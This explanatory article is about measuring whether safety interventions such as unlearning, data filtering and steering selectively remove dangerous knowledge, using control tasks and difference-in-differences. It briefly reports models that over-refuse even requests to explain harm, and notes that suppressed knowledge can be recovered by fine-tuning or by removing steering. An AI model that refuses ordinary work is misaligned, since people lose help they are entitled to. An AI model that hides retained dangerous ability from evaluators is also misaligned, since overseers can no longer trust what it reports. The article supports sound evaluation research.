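# Using non-sensitive control tasks to separate safety effects from general capability shifts

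## Why a lower score on dangerous tasks may not be a safety effect

Control tasks are harmless tests that researchers run on an AI model alongside tests of a dangerous ability. They help show whether a change made for safety reduced that ability in particular or made the model worse in general. The question comes up mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. These models store information about poetry, tax law and virology in one shared set of parameters, the numbers set during training, so an attempt to remove the virology can easily damage the rest.

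An intervention is the change whose safety effect someone wants to measure. Data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject before the model can learn from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch after dropping the roughly 8% of documents that contained at least two words from a list of biothreat terms. Unlearning trains a finished model further to suppress particular knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists unintended effects on other capabilities among unlearning's known weaknesses. Safety training teaches a model to behave as its developer wants, especially to refuse harmful requests. Steering changes the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes, while it runs, without changing its parameters.

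A sensitive task tests the dangerous ability or behaviour that the intervention targets. A control task is a harmless task that the intervention should not affect, but that general capability should affect in the same way as it affects the sensitive task. Repeating a word on request would be a poor control task, because a model that has become much worse can often still do it, so the test would not show the decline.

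### The usual pair of tests

The most common sensitive test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had experts write multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. To avoid publishing hazardous knowledge, they chose questions on its precursors, neighbours and components. In their view, a model with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together into a weapon, but a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help. The inference from a low score needs the most care after an intervention.

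MMLU is the usual control. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* to measure how broadly a model has learned. Its questions cover 57 subjects and were collected by students from practice exams and similar free sources. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, still used the same pair of tests to compare their method with nine unlearning methods.

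Each question in either test has four possible answers, so random guessing gives 25%. A fall from 65% to 45% therefore halves the model's margin above chance. However, a model can score above 25% without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also reported MMLU scores with and without biology, because some MMLU subjects overlap with the material they had filtered out.

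### Three causes of a lower score

A model's WMDP score may fall after an intervention because the model has lost the dangerous ability, because it still has the ability but declines to use it, or because it has become worse at everything. The WMDP score alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

The developer hopes that a lower score means the model has lost the dangerous ability. Rathi and Radford (2026) give a fairly clean example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in and filtered medical text out of the training data. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not do noticeably worse on the parts of MMLU that cover biology, other sciences and the humanities. On medical text, the largest model trained with their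 strongest filter did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

Refusal lowers the score without removing the knowledge. The size of the drop depends partly on how refusals are scored. According to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), giving refusals a score of zero shows how the released model performs in practice, and leaving them out shows how well it does on the requests it accepts. The experiments in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) produced some models that refused nearly every request involving harmful content, even requests to recognise or explain the harm, so ordinary testing could not show what those models could still do.

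Multiple-choice tests reduce this problem but don't remove it. Li and colleagues took whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable as its answer, so the model could not refuse in words. To check whether an unlearned model still held knowledge that didn't show in its answers, they trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to pick out the right answer from the model's activations. The probe did only slightly better than chance.

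General damage is easiest to see in the crudest unlearning method, gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to make a text more probable. Gradient ascent adjusts them to make hazardous text less probable, and nothing in the basic procedure preserves performance on other text. When Jin and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5, an open model, the score on the biology part of WMDP fell from 83.2% to 25.0%, exactly chance, which would look like a perfect result on its own. But the MMLU score fell almost as far, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 85.8% to zero.

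*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that, after gradient ascent, answered a question about the professions of someone's parents by repeating the word "always". The model scored 0.00, the best possible value, on all three of the paper's standard measures of forgetting.

Most cases are less extreme. The table lists the gradient ascent result alongside four others. Two of these come from *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compares ways of collecting the text that a model should forget.

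| Unlearning method and model | WMDP biology score (%) | MMLU score (%) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent, Qwen3.5 | 83.2 → 25.0 | 82.4 → 28.1 | Jin and colleagues |
| Representation Rerouting with automatically filtered text, Mistral-7B | 67.5 → 37.5 | 59.6 → 28.6 | Zhu and colleagues |
| RMU with generated lists of key facts, Mistral-7B | 67.5 → 45.7 | 59.6 → 62.8 | Zhu and colleagues |
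| SSD, Zephyr-7B | 65.5 → 55.2 | 58.5 → 41.5 | Li, Pan and colleagues |
| CUT, Zephyr-7B | 65.5 → 29.3 | 58.5 → 57.0 | Li, Pan and colleagues |

SSD lowered the model's score by 17 points on general knowledge and only 10 on hazardous biology, so the lower WMDP score is no evidence of a targeted effect. CUT, the method introduced with WMDP, lowered the score by 36 points on the sensitive test and 1.5 on the control, which is the pattern a developer wants.

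The Representation Rerouting row is harder to interpret. The drops of 30 and 31 points in the two scores suggest general damage, but the same model's GSM8K score fell only from 50.2% to 45.0%, so the damage was uneven across tasks. Zhu and colleagues also report the opposite case, which MMLU alone would have missed. When they used a cybersecurity collection called CTFTime to unlearn hacking knowledge from the same model, MMLU stayed where it was while GSM8K fell from 50.2% to 4.5%.

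A general capability shift is a change in performance across all kinds of tasks, sensitive or not. A claim about safety normally needs a selective effect, which is the part of the change on sensitive tasks that the general shift does not explain. The same reasoning applies when the sensitive task tests behaviour instead of knowledge. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compared how misaligned models became under different interventions, then ran every model on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge to check that lost capability did not explain the differences. Most scores on these tests stayed within a narrow band.

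### Why the cause matters for a release

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what people will be able to do with it, including people who try to get around its safeguards. A lower score affects that decision differently depending on its cause.

General damage makes a model less useful for legitimate work, and it does not reliably predict what the same treatment will do to the next model. Jin and colleagues tried an unlearning method called SatImp on three models. On Gemma 4, the WMDP biology score and MMLU each fell by about 17 points. On Qwen3.5, which started with higher scores on both tests, neither fell by as much as 3 points. On Intern-S2, which started a little higher still, they fell by about 10 and 7 points, so the damage does not shrink steadily as models get stronger. A developer who took the Gemma result for a safety effect and planned around it would have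 found most of the effect missing on Qwen3.5. SatImp still damaged Qwen3.5, cutting its scores on two other tests, of science questions and everyday reasoning, to little more than half their original values.

Refusal can provide real protection, but how long it lasts depends heavily on whether the developer publishes the model's weights (its parameters). Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments that include malicious fine-tuning, which is further training meant to bring out harmful abilities. Refusal protects more when the model stays on the developer's servers, though users can sometimes persuade the model to comply.

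Evaluators therefore try to measure ability and safeguards separately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI companies' safety frameworks commonly require them to evaluate a model's capability before adding protections and to analyze the remaining risk afterwards. British and American government evaluators took a similar approach when they tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. They switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models used for comparison, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes. The website of NIST, the US standards agency, lists Kimi K3's success rate at developing exploits separately from the failure of its safeguards to stop it from trying.

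Lost ability and withheld ability can be harder to tell apart than these procedures might suggest. RMU, an unlearning method, pushes a model's activations on hazardous text in a random direction and keeps its activations on ordinary text roughly unchanged. When Jin and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5, the WMDP biology score fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, while the score on MMLU, the control task, did not change. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed, and the WMDP score rose back to 78.3%. The control had correctly ruled out a loss of general knowledge, but it could not show whether the hazardous knowledge was gone or only suppressed.

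Steering raises the same doubt more directly. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered a model's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 43.1% to 26.5%, and its MMLU score by less than a point. It didn't change the model's parameters, so anyone who has them can run the model without the steering. Filtering seems to have a more lasting effect. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat text, far more than the unlearned and safety-trained models in the same comparison.

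### When a general gain hides a safety effect

General improvement in a model can also hide a real, selective reduction in a dangerous ability. If the model improves overall while an intervention reduces that ability, the sensitive score may fall only a little, stay flat or even rise, making the intervention look like a failure. The RMU row in the table is a mild case. The model lost about 22 points on hazardous biology while its MMLU score rose by 3, so if MMLU is a fair control, the raw fall slightly understates the selective effect.

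New models often show large gains because developers usually combine safety work with new training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in a hacking test, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor and 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts to hacking material. Sometimes the safety intervention itself seems to produce the gain. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that adding safety material early in training reduced general capability only slightly and in some cases appeared to improve it. The researchers attribute the improvement to the high quality of the added text.

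### A running example

The following example is hypothetical, and later references to it use the same numbers. A developer tests a model on 400 sensitive questions and 400 control questions, both before and after applying an intervention.

| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive questions | 280 of 400 correct (70%) | 200 of 400 correct (50%) | −20 points |
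| Control questions | 288 of 400 correct (72%) | 264 of 400 correct (66%) | −6 points |

The 20-point fall in the sensitive score means that the model now gets 80 fewer sensitive questions right. Lost ability, refusal and general damage could each explain this equally well, so the fall alone doesn't support the claim the developer would like to make, that the intervention cut the dangerous ability by 20 points. General damage on the scale of gradient ascent is unlikely, since the model still answers two thirds of the control questions correctly. But it also gets 24 fewer of those right, on material that the intervention should have left alone, so some of the 20 points may come from a general decline. How many depends on what the sensitive score would have been if the intervention had had no selective effect, which nobody can observe directly.

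## Stating the claim and calculating the difference-in-differences

Evaluators can estimate that unobservable score by assuming that, without a selective effect, the sensitive score would have changed by as much as the control score did. In the invented example, the control score fell by 6 points, so the sensitive score would have fallen from 70% to 64%. It actually fell to 50%, so under this assumption the selective effect accounts for the remaining 14 points.

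Economists call the calculation difference-in-differences. If S₀ and S₁ are the sensitive scores before and after the intervention, and C₀ and C₁ are the control scores, then

D = (S₁ − S₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

and in the example

D = (50 − 70) − (66 − 72) = −20 − (−6) = −14 points.

A negative D means that the sensitive score fell further than the control score, or rose by less.

### From a claim to a quantity

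"This made the model safer" is too vague to calculate. A developer could instead say, "The intervention lowered accuracy on these 400 sensitive questions by 14 percentage points more than on these 400 control questions." That sentence only describes four scores, so there is little to dispute apart from sampling error. The stronger claim, that the intervention selectively reduced the dangerous ability by 14 points, also requires the drop on the control questions to equal the drop that general damage caused on the sensitive questions.

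Leaving out either of the inner subtractions can mislead. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which tested AI agents that operate phones, shows what can happen when someone looks only at the sensitive outcome. When the researchers withheld the screenshot, the agents took fewer unsafe actions, which would look like a gain in safety. But the share of responses that matched neither the safe nor the unsafe action rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, averaged across models, because the agents had lost information they needed to act on the screen at all.

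Comparing only the scores after the intervention causes a different problem, because it includes any gap that already existed. The model in the example ends up at 50% on the sensitive questions and 66% on the controls, but 2 points of that 16-point gap were there before the intervention. Taking each gap as sensitive minus control and subtracting the old one from the new one gives −16 − (−2) = −14 points, the same D as before. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) addresses the same problem in measuring how much usefulness a model loses to safety training in different languages. A model may give worse answers in one language because of the training or because it was always weaker in that language, so the study compares each safety-trained model with a counterpart that did not have the training.

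### When general damage is uneven

The parallel-change assumption is that, without a selective effect, both task sets would have changed by the same amount on the chosen scale. The scale matters because equal changes in percentage points are usually unequal changes in log odds. Economists make a similar assumption about groups of people or firms over time. *A novel method for controlling unobserved confounding using double confounders* calls this assumption strict because any hidden factor that differs between the groups must stay constant over time.

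The assumption is often doubtful for a damaged model. In Zhu and colleagues' hacking experiment, the MMLU score stayed the same while the mathematics score fell sharply, so an evaluator could have got very different values of D depending on which test they used as the control.

A little algebra shows how large the error can be. Let g be the general capability shift, which is negative if the model got worse. Suppose that it changes the sensitive score by a·g and the control score by b·g, so that a and b measure how strongly each task set responds to general damage. Let E be the selective effect. Then

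S₁ − S₀ = E + a·g

C₁ − C₀ = b·g

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

D = E + (a − b)·g.

The term (a − b)·g is the bias. It is zero if both task sets respond equally to general damage or if there was no general damage.

In the example, setting b = 1 and g = −6 reproduces the fall in the control score. If the sensitive tasks are one and a half times as responsive, so that a = 1.5, general damage lowers their score by 9 points instead of 6. The selective effect is then −20 − (−9) = −11 points. D is still −14, which is the selective effect plus a bias of 0.5 × (−6) = −3.

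Such a mismatch can easily arise when the sensitive tasks have more steps than the controls. Suppose general damage lowers a model's chance of getting any single step right from 95% to 93%. Its success rate falls by 2 points on a one-step task, but from about 60% to 48% on a task that requires getting ten independent steps right. An evaluator who used the short task as a control for the long one would find a selective effect of roughly 9 points where none exists.

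The next table keeps the four scores of the invented example fixed and varies only a, with b = 1.

| Response of sensitive tasks to damage (a) | General damage to sensitive score | Selective effect (E) | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −3 points | −17 points | −14 points |
| 1 | −6 points | −14 points | −14 points |
| 1.5 | −9 points | −11 points | −14 points |
| 2 | −12 points | −8 points | −14 points |
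| 3.33 | −20 points | 0 | −14 points |

D is the same in every row, so the four scores alone cannot show which row is right. Placebo interventions can help estimate a and b. Even without an estimate, the last row shows that general damage could explain the whole fall only if it affected the sensitive tasks more than three times as much as the controls. Readers can then judge whether that is plausible for the tasks used.

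Because the bias is proportional to g, a poor match between the task sets adds little bias when the general shift is small. This is one reason to prefer interventions that leave the control score almost unchanged. But the control score also barely changes when b is close to zero, as with the task of repeating a word, even if the intervention has badly damaged the model. The formula then counts all the general damage to the sensitive tasks as a selective effect.

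If the model's general capability improved, the bias reverses. If the selective effect is again −11 points, with a = 1.5 and b = 1, but g is +6, the sensitive score falls by only 2 points because the general improvement adds 9. The control score rises by 6. D is therefore −8, and the developer would understate the selective effect by 3 points.

### When the intervention reaches the control tasks

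The algebra so far assumes that the intervention affects the control score only through general capability. Spillover breaks this assumption. An intervention aimed at dangerous virology may also remove some ordinary biology knowledge, and the model will then do worse on biology control questions for a reason that has little to do with general damage. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also reported MMLU without biology.

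If s is the effect of spillover on the control score, then

C₁ − C₀ = b·g + s

D = E + (a − b)·g − s.

When the intervention lowers both scores, E and s are both negative, and subtracting s moves D towards zero. Suppose that 2 of the 6 points lost on the control questions came from spillover and that general damage affects both task sets equally. General damage then accounts for 4 points on each set, and the selective effect is −20 − (−4) = −16 points. D is still −14 because the developer has subtracted the 2 points of spillover, which are part of the intended effect, along with the damage.

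Spillover and unequal response can also cancel out. If a = 1.5, b = 1, g = −4 and s = −2, general damage lowers the sensitive-task score by 6 points, and the selective effect is −14. D is also −14, but only because the error of −2 points from unequal response offsets the error of +2 from spillover. If an evaluator then replaced the control questions with ones that had no spillover, D would be −16, which is less accurate even though the new controls are better in that respect.

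Control tasks close to the sensitive subject probably respond to general damage much as the sensitive tasks do, but they are the most exposed to spillover. Distant tasks avoid most of the spillover but give weaker grounds for assuming that a equals b.

### Where the design comes from

The best-known use of difference-in-differences is probably Card and Krueger's (1994) *Minimum Wages and Employment*. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour on April 1, 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania left its minimum unchanged. Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the rise and again about eight months after it. The paper cites earlier comparisons of affected and unaffected businesses, including some from the 1960s.

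Average employment rose from 20.4 to 21.0 full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant in New Jersey and fell from 23.3 to 21.2 in Pennsylvania. The difference-in-differences was a gain of 2.76 workers, or 13%, for New Jersey, the opposite of what standard economic theory predicted. Most of that gain comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result depends heavily on whether New Jersey would have had a similar fall without the new law.

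Card and Krueger tested this with a second comparison group, New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5.00 or more and so had little reason to respond to the new minimum. These restaurants lost 2.16 workers on average, compared with 2.28 at the Pennsylvania restaurants that gave usable figures in both surveys. An AI evaluator can similarly use two sets of control tasks on different subjects. If both sets give about the same D, the result is less likely to come from a peculiarity of one set, although damage could still affect both sets less than it affects the sensitive tasks.

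The choice of scale also affected the estimate in this study. In one version of the analysis, the law appeared to raise employment by 14% at the lowest-paying New Jersey restaurants. Measuring each restaurant's change in proportion to its size cut the estimate to 7%.

Two other economists, Neumark and Wascher, questioned the data in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*. They obtained payroll records from 230 restaurants in the same four chains. In the full sample, the standard deviation of employment changes was three times as large in the telephone survey as in the payroll records. Subtracting the control group's change can remove the effect of a recession that hits both states, but random errors in the two groups do not cancel, so the difference is noisier than either average.

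Epidemiologists use much the same design. If people who get a flu vaccine are healthier on average than people who don't, they will probably also break fewer hips, which the vaccine cannot prevent. A difference in broken hips would therefore suggest that the two groups differed from the start. Broken hips are a negative control outcome, an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but the same hidden factors can. Lipsitch and colleagues described a framework for such controls in 2010, and *Negative controls and how to use them* still follows it.

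That guidance paper separates detecting bias from correcting it, a distinction that applies well to AI evaluations. A developer who reports that MMLU barely changed is using it to detect general damage. Calculating D uses the control score to correct for damage, which is more demanding because the score must reflect the right amount of damage. *Experiment-selector cross-validated targeted maximum likelihood estimator for hybrid RCT-external data studies* (2022) gives two conditions for correcting bias by subtraction. The same hidden factors must affect both the main outcome and the negative control, and their effects on the two must be equal on an additive scale. If general damage takes the place of the hidden factors, the second condition becomes a = b.

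Controls can fail even to detect bias. According to *Negative controls*, a control result near zero may come from opposing biases that cancel each other out, and a biased control result does not necessarily mean that the main comparison has the same bias.

The term "control task" already had a meaning in language-model research. Probes, like the classifier that Li and colleagues trained on an unlearned model's activations, can also detect whether a word is a noun or a verb, but a powerful probe may score well by memorising words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels had no linguistic meaning, the probe could succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy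 on the control task.

Two probes with nearly equal accuracy on parts of speech differed widely in selectivity. A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, still presents the method as a way to judge probes.

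Selectivity is a single difference between two scores, with no before and after. But Hewitt and Liang in effect calculated a difference-in-differences when they compared two layers of a language model called ELMo. The linear probe's accuracy on parts of speech was 0.6 points lower on the second layer than on the first. Selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4, so accuracy on the random labels fell by 6.0 points. D is −0.6 − (−6.0) = +5.4 points in favour of the second layer.

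Later work on probes found that a control did not measure what its designers had assumed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The researchers traced the contradiction to the assumption that a model's activations hold no information useful for the random task, so any success must come from the probe.

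A control also addresses only the alternative explanation it was designed to test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. One control gave all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe could learn only from position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, to check whether the probe could separate successes from failures there. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than the shuffled control.

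### Running the same model with and without the intervention

No one could observe the same New Jersey restaurant in 1992 both with and without the higher minimum wage. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients. Some try to solve it by measuring how the treated and untreated groups differed before anyone took the drug, then subtracting that difference from the later one. According to *Triangulating Instrumental Variable, confounder adjustment and difference-in-difference methods for comparative effectiveness research*, the estimate is biased if the effect of hidden factors changes over time.

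AI evaluators can often run the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters, with and without the intervention. This is easiest with steering, which they can switch off. *PRISM* (2026), a study of changes to activations in models that use software tools, reports paired changes from baseline. In one set of comparisons, each condition uses the same 40 scenarios in five languages with four random seeds each, for 800 responses per condition. For unlearning or safety training, the developer can keep the checkpoint from just before the intervention. Data filtering takes more compute to test this way because it requires two full training runs, and even runs with identical data can differ somewhat by chance.

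When such a comparison is possible, the passage of time is no longer a confounder (a hidden factor that could produce the difference by itself). Card and Krueger needed Pennsylvania as a control group to find out how the law had affected employment. In the invented example, however, evaluators who run one checkpoint both ways already know that, apart from sampling error, the intervention caused the whole 20-point fall. They need the control tasks to divide that fall into a general and a selective part.

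Running the model more times won't separate the safety effect from the general capability shift, because both are present in every run with the intervention. It also won't make the two task sets equally sensitive to damage. A thousand repetitions would give a very precise value of D, but if a is 1.5, that value would still be about 3 points too large.

### Comparing two verdicts instead of testing the difference

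Many evaluators test separately whether the sensitive score and the control score changed significantly, then compare the two results without ever calculating D. This is a mistake, as the invented example shows.

A p-value just above 5% is a poor reason to treat a change in the control score as zero. Suppose an evaluator treats the runs before and after the intervention as independent samples. The 20-point fall in the sensitive score is far too large to attribute to chance. The 6-point fall in the control score has a p-value of about 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least this large about 7% of the time. Because this is above the usual 5% threshold, the evaluator reports that the dangerous ability fell significantly while general ability did not, and credits the intervention with all 20 points. This treats the control change as zero, although the best estimate of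 it is still −6.

The same reasoning can lead to a safety claim even when the sensitive and control scores fall by almost the same amount. If the sensitive score had fallen from 70% to 63%, the p-value for that change would be about 0.04. The sensitive change would still be significant and the control change would not, but the falls would be 7 and 6 points, so D would be −1. Chance alone would produce a D at least that far from zero about 80% of the time.

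*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) describes a real case from research on how well models learn different languages. Language models tend to predict text less well in agglutinative languages such as Finnish, which build long words out of many parts, than in fusional languages such as Spanish, where one ending can carry several pieces of grammatical information. To test whether unequal amounts of training data explained this gap, Arnett and Bergen examined models whose training data was adjusted for how many bytes each language needs to express the same content. The models still did worse on agglutinative languages on average, but the difference had a p-value of 0.077. Arnett and Bergen concluded that the gap had disappeared and that data size had caused it.

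In an appendix, Poelman and colleagues object that Arnett and Bergen compared the results of two tests, when the question calls for one test of the difference. Arnett and Bergen had in effect tested whether the gap differed from zero before the adjustment and again afterwards, but not whether it shrank. A tiny reduction could push a p-value from just under the significance threshold to just over it, and the adjustment would then seem to explain the whole gap. Testing each group's change separately would not have helped either, since both averages could fall significantly by the same amount and leave the gap unchanged. The two sets of models also differed in their languages, vocabulary sizes and training data, so even a proven reduction would have had several possible causes.

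The appendix also notes that when a researcher counts a non-significant result as success, weak evidence makes success easier. An evaluator with 100 control questions instead of 400 would get a p-value of about 0.36 for the same 6-point fall, and might feel more confident that general ability was intact after doing a worse test. A stricter significance threshold also makes a non-significant result more likely. Anyone who wants to claim that the control score did not change needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the change is smaller than a limit fixed in advance.

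Comparing only whether each change is significant can also hide a selective effect. If the control score in the invented example had fallen by 10 points, both falls would be clearly significant, and an evaluator might attribute both entirely to general damage, even though D would be −10.

As a remedy, Poelman and colleagues recommend calculating the change in the gap and dividing it by its own standard error, which combines the uncertainty in all four averages. D is also built from four averages, so the same test works for it. In the original example, with the runs again treated as independent samples, D is −14 points with a p-value of about 0.003.

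## Choosing control tasks by subject and skill

The value of D depends on which harmless questions the developer uses for comparison. In the invented example, these are ordinary questions from the same field as the sensitive ones, and the score on them fell by 6 points. The score on a set of history questions might barely have changed, and almost all of the 20-point fall on the sensitive questions would then have counted as selective. The score on harmless questions about the same organisms might have fallen by much more than 6 points, and little of the 20-point fall would then have counted as selective.

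Control tasks are near or far depending on how much of their subject and skills they share with the sensitive tasks. Near controls are more exposed to spillover, while far controls can miss damage to capabilities close to the target. Evaluators therefore usually do best with several sets at different distances, and they can build each set by the same procedure.

### Building a control set

An evaluator starts by listing the skills that the sensitive task needs. Suppose the model must read a description of a failed attempt to grow a dangerous virus and work out what went wrong. It has to follow a long document, know what each reagent does, check the dilutions and notice a missing step, and only a small part of that is specific to the virus.

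One way to check such a list is to give the model the missing knowledge and see whether it can do the rest of the task. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from biology paper abstracts, then asked each question with and without the abstract. Their filtered models did well when given the abstract, so they could still read a technical passage and pick the right answer, and mainly lacked the facts. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, made models worse at these questions even with the abstract, so it impaired more than recall.

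The next step is to find harmless tasks that need the same skills. Growing baker's yeast, for example, can fail for many of the same reasons as growing a virus. A reasonable control for a hacking task is finding and fixing an ordinary bug in a program of similar size. The controls should also be about as hard as the sensitive tasks, and matching difficulty is a separate problem.

The two sets should then match in format, length, language, tools and grader. Format alone can change the result considerably. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter lowered the score on hazardous biology by 7.6 points when the prompt listed all four options and by 11.9 points when the model rated each answer separately, though the two versions use somewhat different questions. An evaluator who used one format for the sensitive subject and the other for the control could mistake part of this difference for a safety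 effect.

Filtering could also have removed exam-style documents along with the biology, leaving the model less used to multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their biology filter caught. Both models gained about 2 points on the hazardous questions, and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

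Rathi and Radford tested medical knowledge with open-ended questions that people commonly search for online. As a control, they chose Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, because its syntax is quite similar, and they removed its medical questions. The filtered models gave much worse medical answers but showed no major decline on Alpaca. If the control had consisted of multiple-choice questions, a general loss of fluency could have produced the same contrast.

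Length, tools and language matter for a similar reason. If the sensitive task takes fifty terminal commands and the control takes one answer, an intervention that makes the model lose track during long tasks will look selective. An intervention that damages the model's Chinese will also look selective if the sensitive prompts are in Chinese and the controls are in English.

Subject experts should then check whether a correct answer to each control question would help someone cause harm, and whether the developer would want the model to keep giving that answer. If the developer would be content to lose the answer, the question belongs with the sensitive tasks or in neither set. O'Brien and colleagues excluded MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions even from their biology control, because those subjects overlap with WMDP.

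The same exam questions can be sensitive in one study and a control in another. Rathi and Radford, who wanted to remove medical knowledge, counted MMLU's college medicine questions as part of the target. Zhu and colleagues, who wanted to remove knowledge of biological weapons, used them as a near control.

Researchers often use language models for at least the first round of screening. Rathi and Radford, for instance, used one to remove medical questions from Alpaca. This is cheap, but someone with laboratory or security experience is probably a better judge of whether an innocent-looking question reveals a missing step.

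### Checking for overlap with the training data

Even a harmless control task can overlap with the data used for the intervention. For data filtering, the simplest check is to run the filter on the control questions. The 6,178 terms on O'Brien and colleagues' list include "bioinformatics" and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme laboratories use to copy DNA. On a labelled test collection that included web pages, only 44% of the documents the list flagged were about the target subject. Filtering on the list alone therefore removes a good deal of ordinary biology, and biology controls are likely to show some spillover.

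Unlearning usually uses a forget set, text that represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, text that represents what the model should keep. Control questions that overlap with either set distort D. If the forget set covers them, spillover lowers the control score and moves D towards zero. If the retain set covers them, the model has been trained on that material, so the control score stays higher than it should and D exaggerates the selective effect.

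*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it can be to find near controls that the forget set does not cover. The researchers took five keywords from each of 200 documents in WMDP's biology forget set and had a language model write a harmless question around each keyword. After they removed invalid questions and any that the forget set could help answer, 105 of the 1,000 questions remained. They think they lost so many because the documents come from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers that contains much benign text. At that rate, a developer who wants 400 near controls may need to draft several thousand questions.

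### Freezing the set

Before anyone runs the modified model, the evaluator should finalize the questions, the grader, the label of each set as near or far, and the comparison that will support the main claim. Otherwise, a developer with several control sets can look at the results and choose the set that gives the most favorable D. The evaluator can safely look at the original model's scores beforehand, which helps with matching difficulty.

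Ko and colleagues trained a second model to write prompts that an unlearned model would answer badly, and kept the prompts that produced gibberish. On the final selection, 98.7% of answers from a model unlearned with RMU received the lowest possible grade. The original model could answer these prompts, so the failures are real and useful for finding what the unlearning broke. But because the researchers chose the prompts by their results, 98.7% is not an estimate of how often the model fails on harmless questions, and subtracting it as a control would be badly misleading.

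A milder form of selection is common in unlearning research. Zhu and colleagues tried many settings for each method and kept the three that best balanced a low WMDP score with good scores on three general tests: a short version of MMLU, the GSM8K mathematics problems and a trivia test. They then reported full MMLU and the same mathematics and trivia tests as evidence of general ability. Choosing settings this way tends to make those controls look a little better than they would on a fresh test. They didn't directly use their separate scores for college biology and college medicine to choose settings, so those scores are more trustworthy as controls.

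### What far controls miss

An intervention can barely change a model's MMLU score while doing a lot of damage on topics close to its target. Ko and colleagues' RMU model lost only about 1 point on MMLU, but on the 105 questions written around keywords from the forget set, its average grade fell from 7.8 out of 10 to 4.5, and 46% of its answers got the lowest grade. Unlike the gibberish prompts, these questions were not based on any particular model's failures, so they make a reasonable near control.

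Format might explain some of this, because the near questions called for written answers and MMLU is multiple choice. A model can sometimes pick the right letter when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. But the same model's grade on MT-Bench, a test of general written answers that also uses a 10-point scale, fell only from 7.3 to 7.0, so most of the damage seems related to the subject.

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, found a similar problem with hacking knowledge. They turned WMDP's cybersecurity texts into question-and-answer pairs, some about attacks and some about ordinary computing, so the sensitive and near sets came from the same process. They compared their method, LIRA, with others, including gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on unwanted text with ordinary training on harmless text.

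On Gemma 2, an open model, gradient difference raised cross-entropy on the ordinary computing questions by 1.9. Cross-entropy measures how improbable a model finds the correct text. In the usual units, a rise of 1.9 means that the model gave each piece of the correct answers roughly one seventh of its former probability. MMLU did not reveal this damage, because the model's score on it rose by 0.9 points. LIRA lowered accuracy on the attack questions by 21 points with no measurable rise in cross-entropy on the computing questions.

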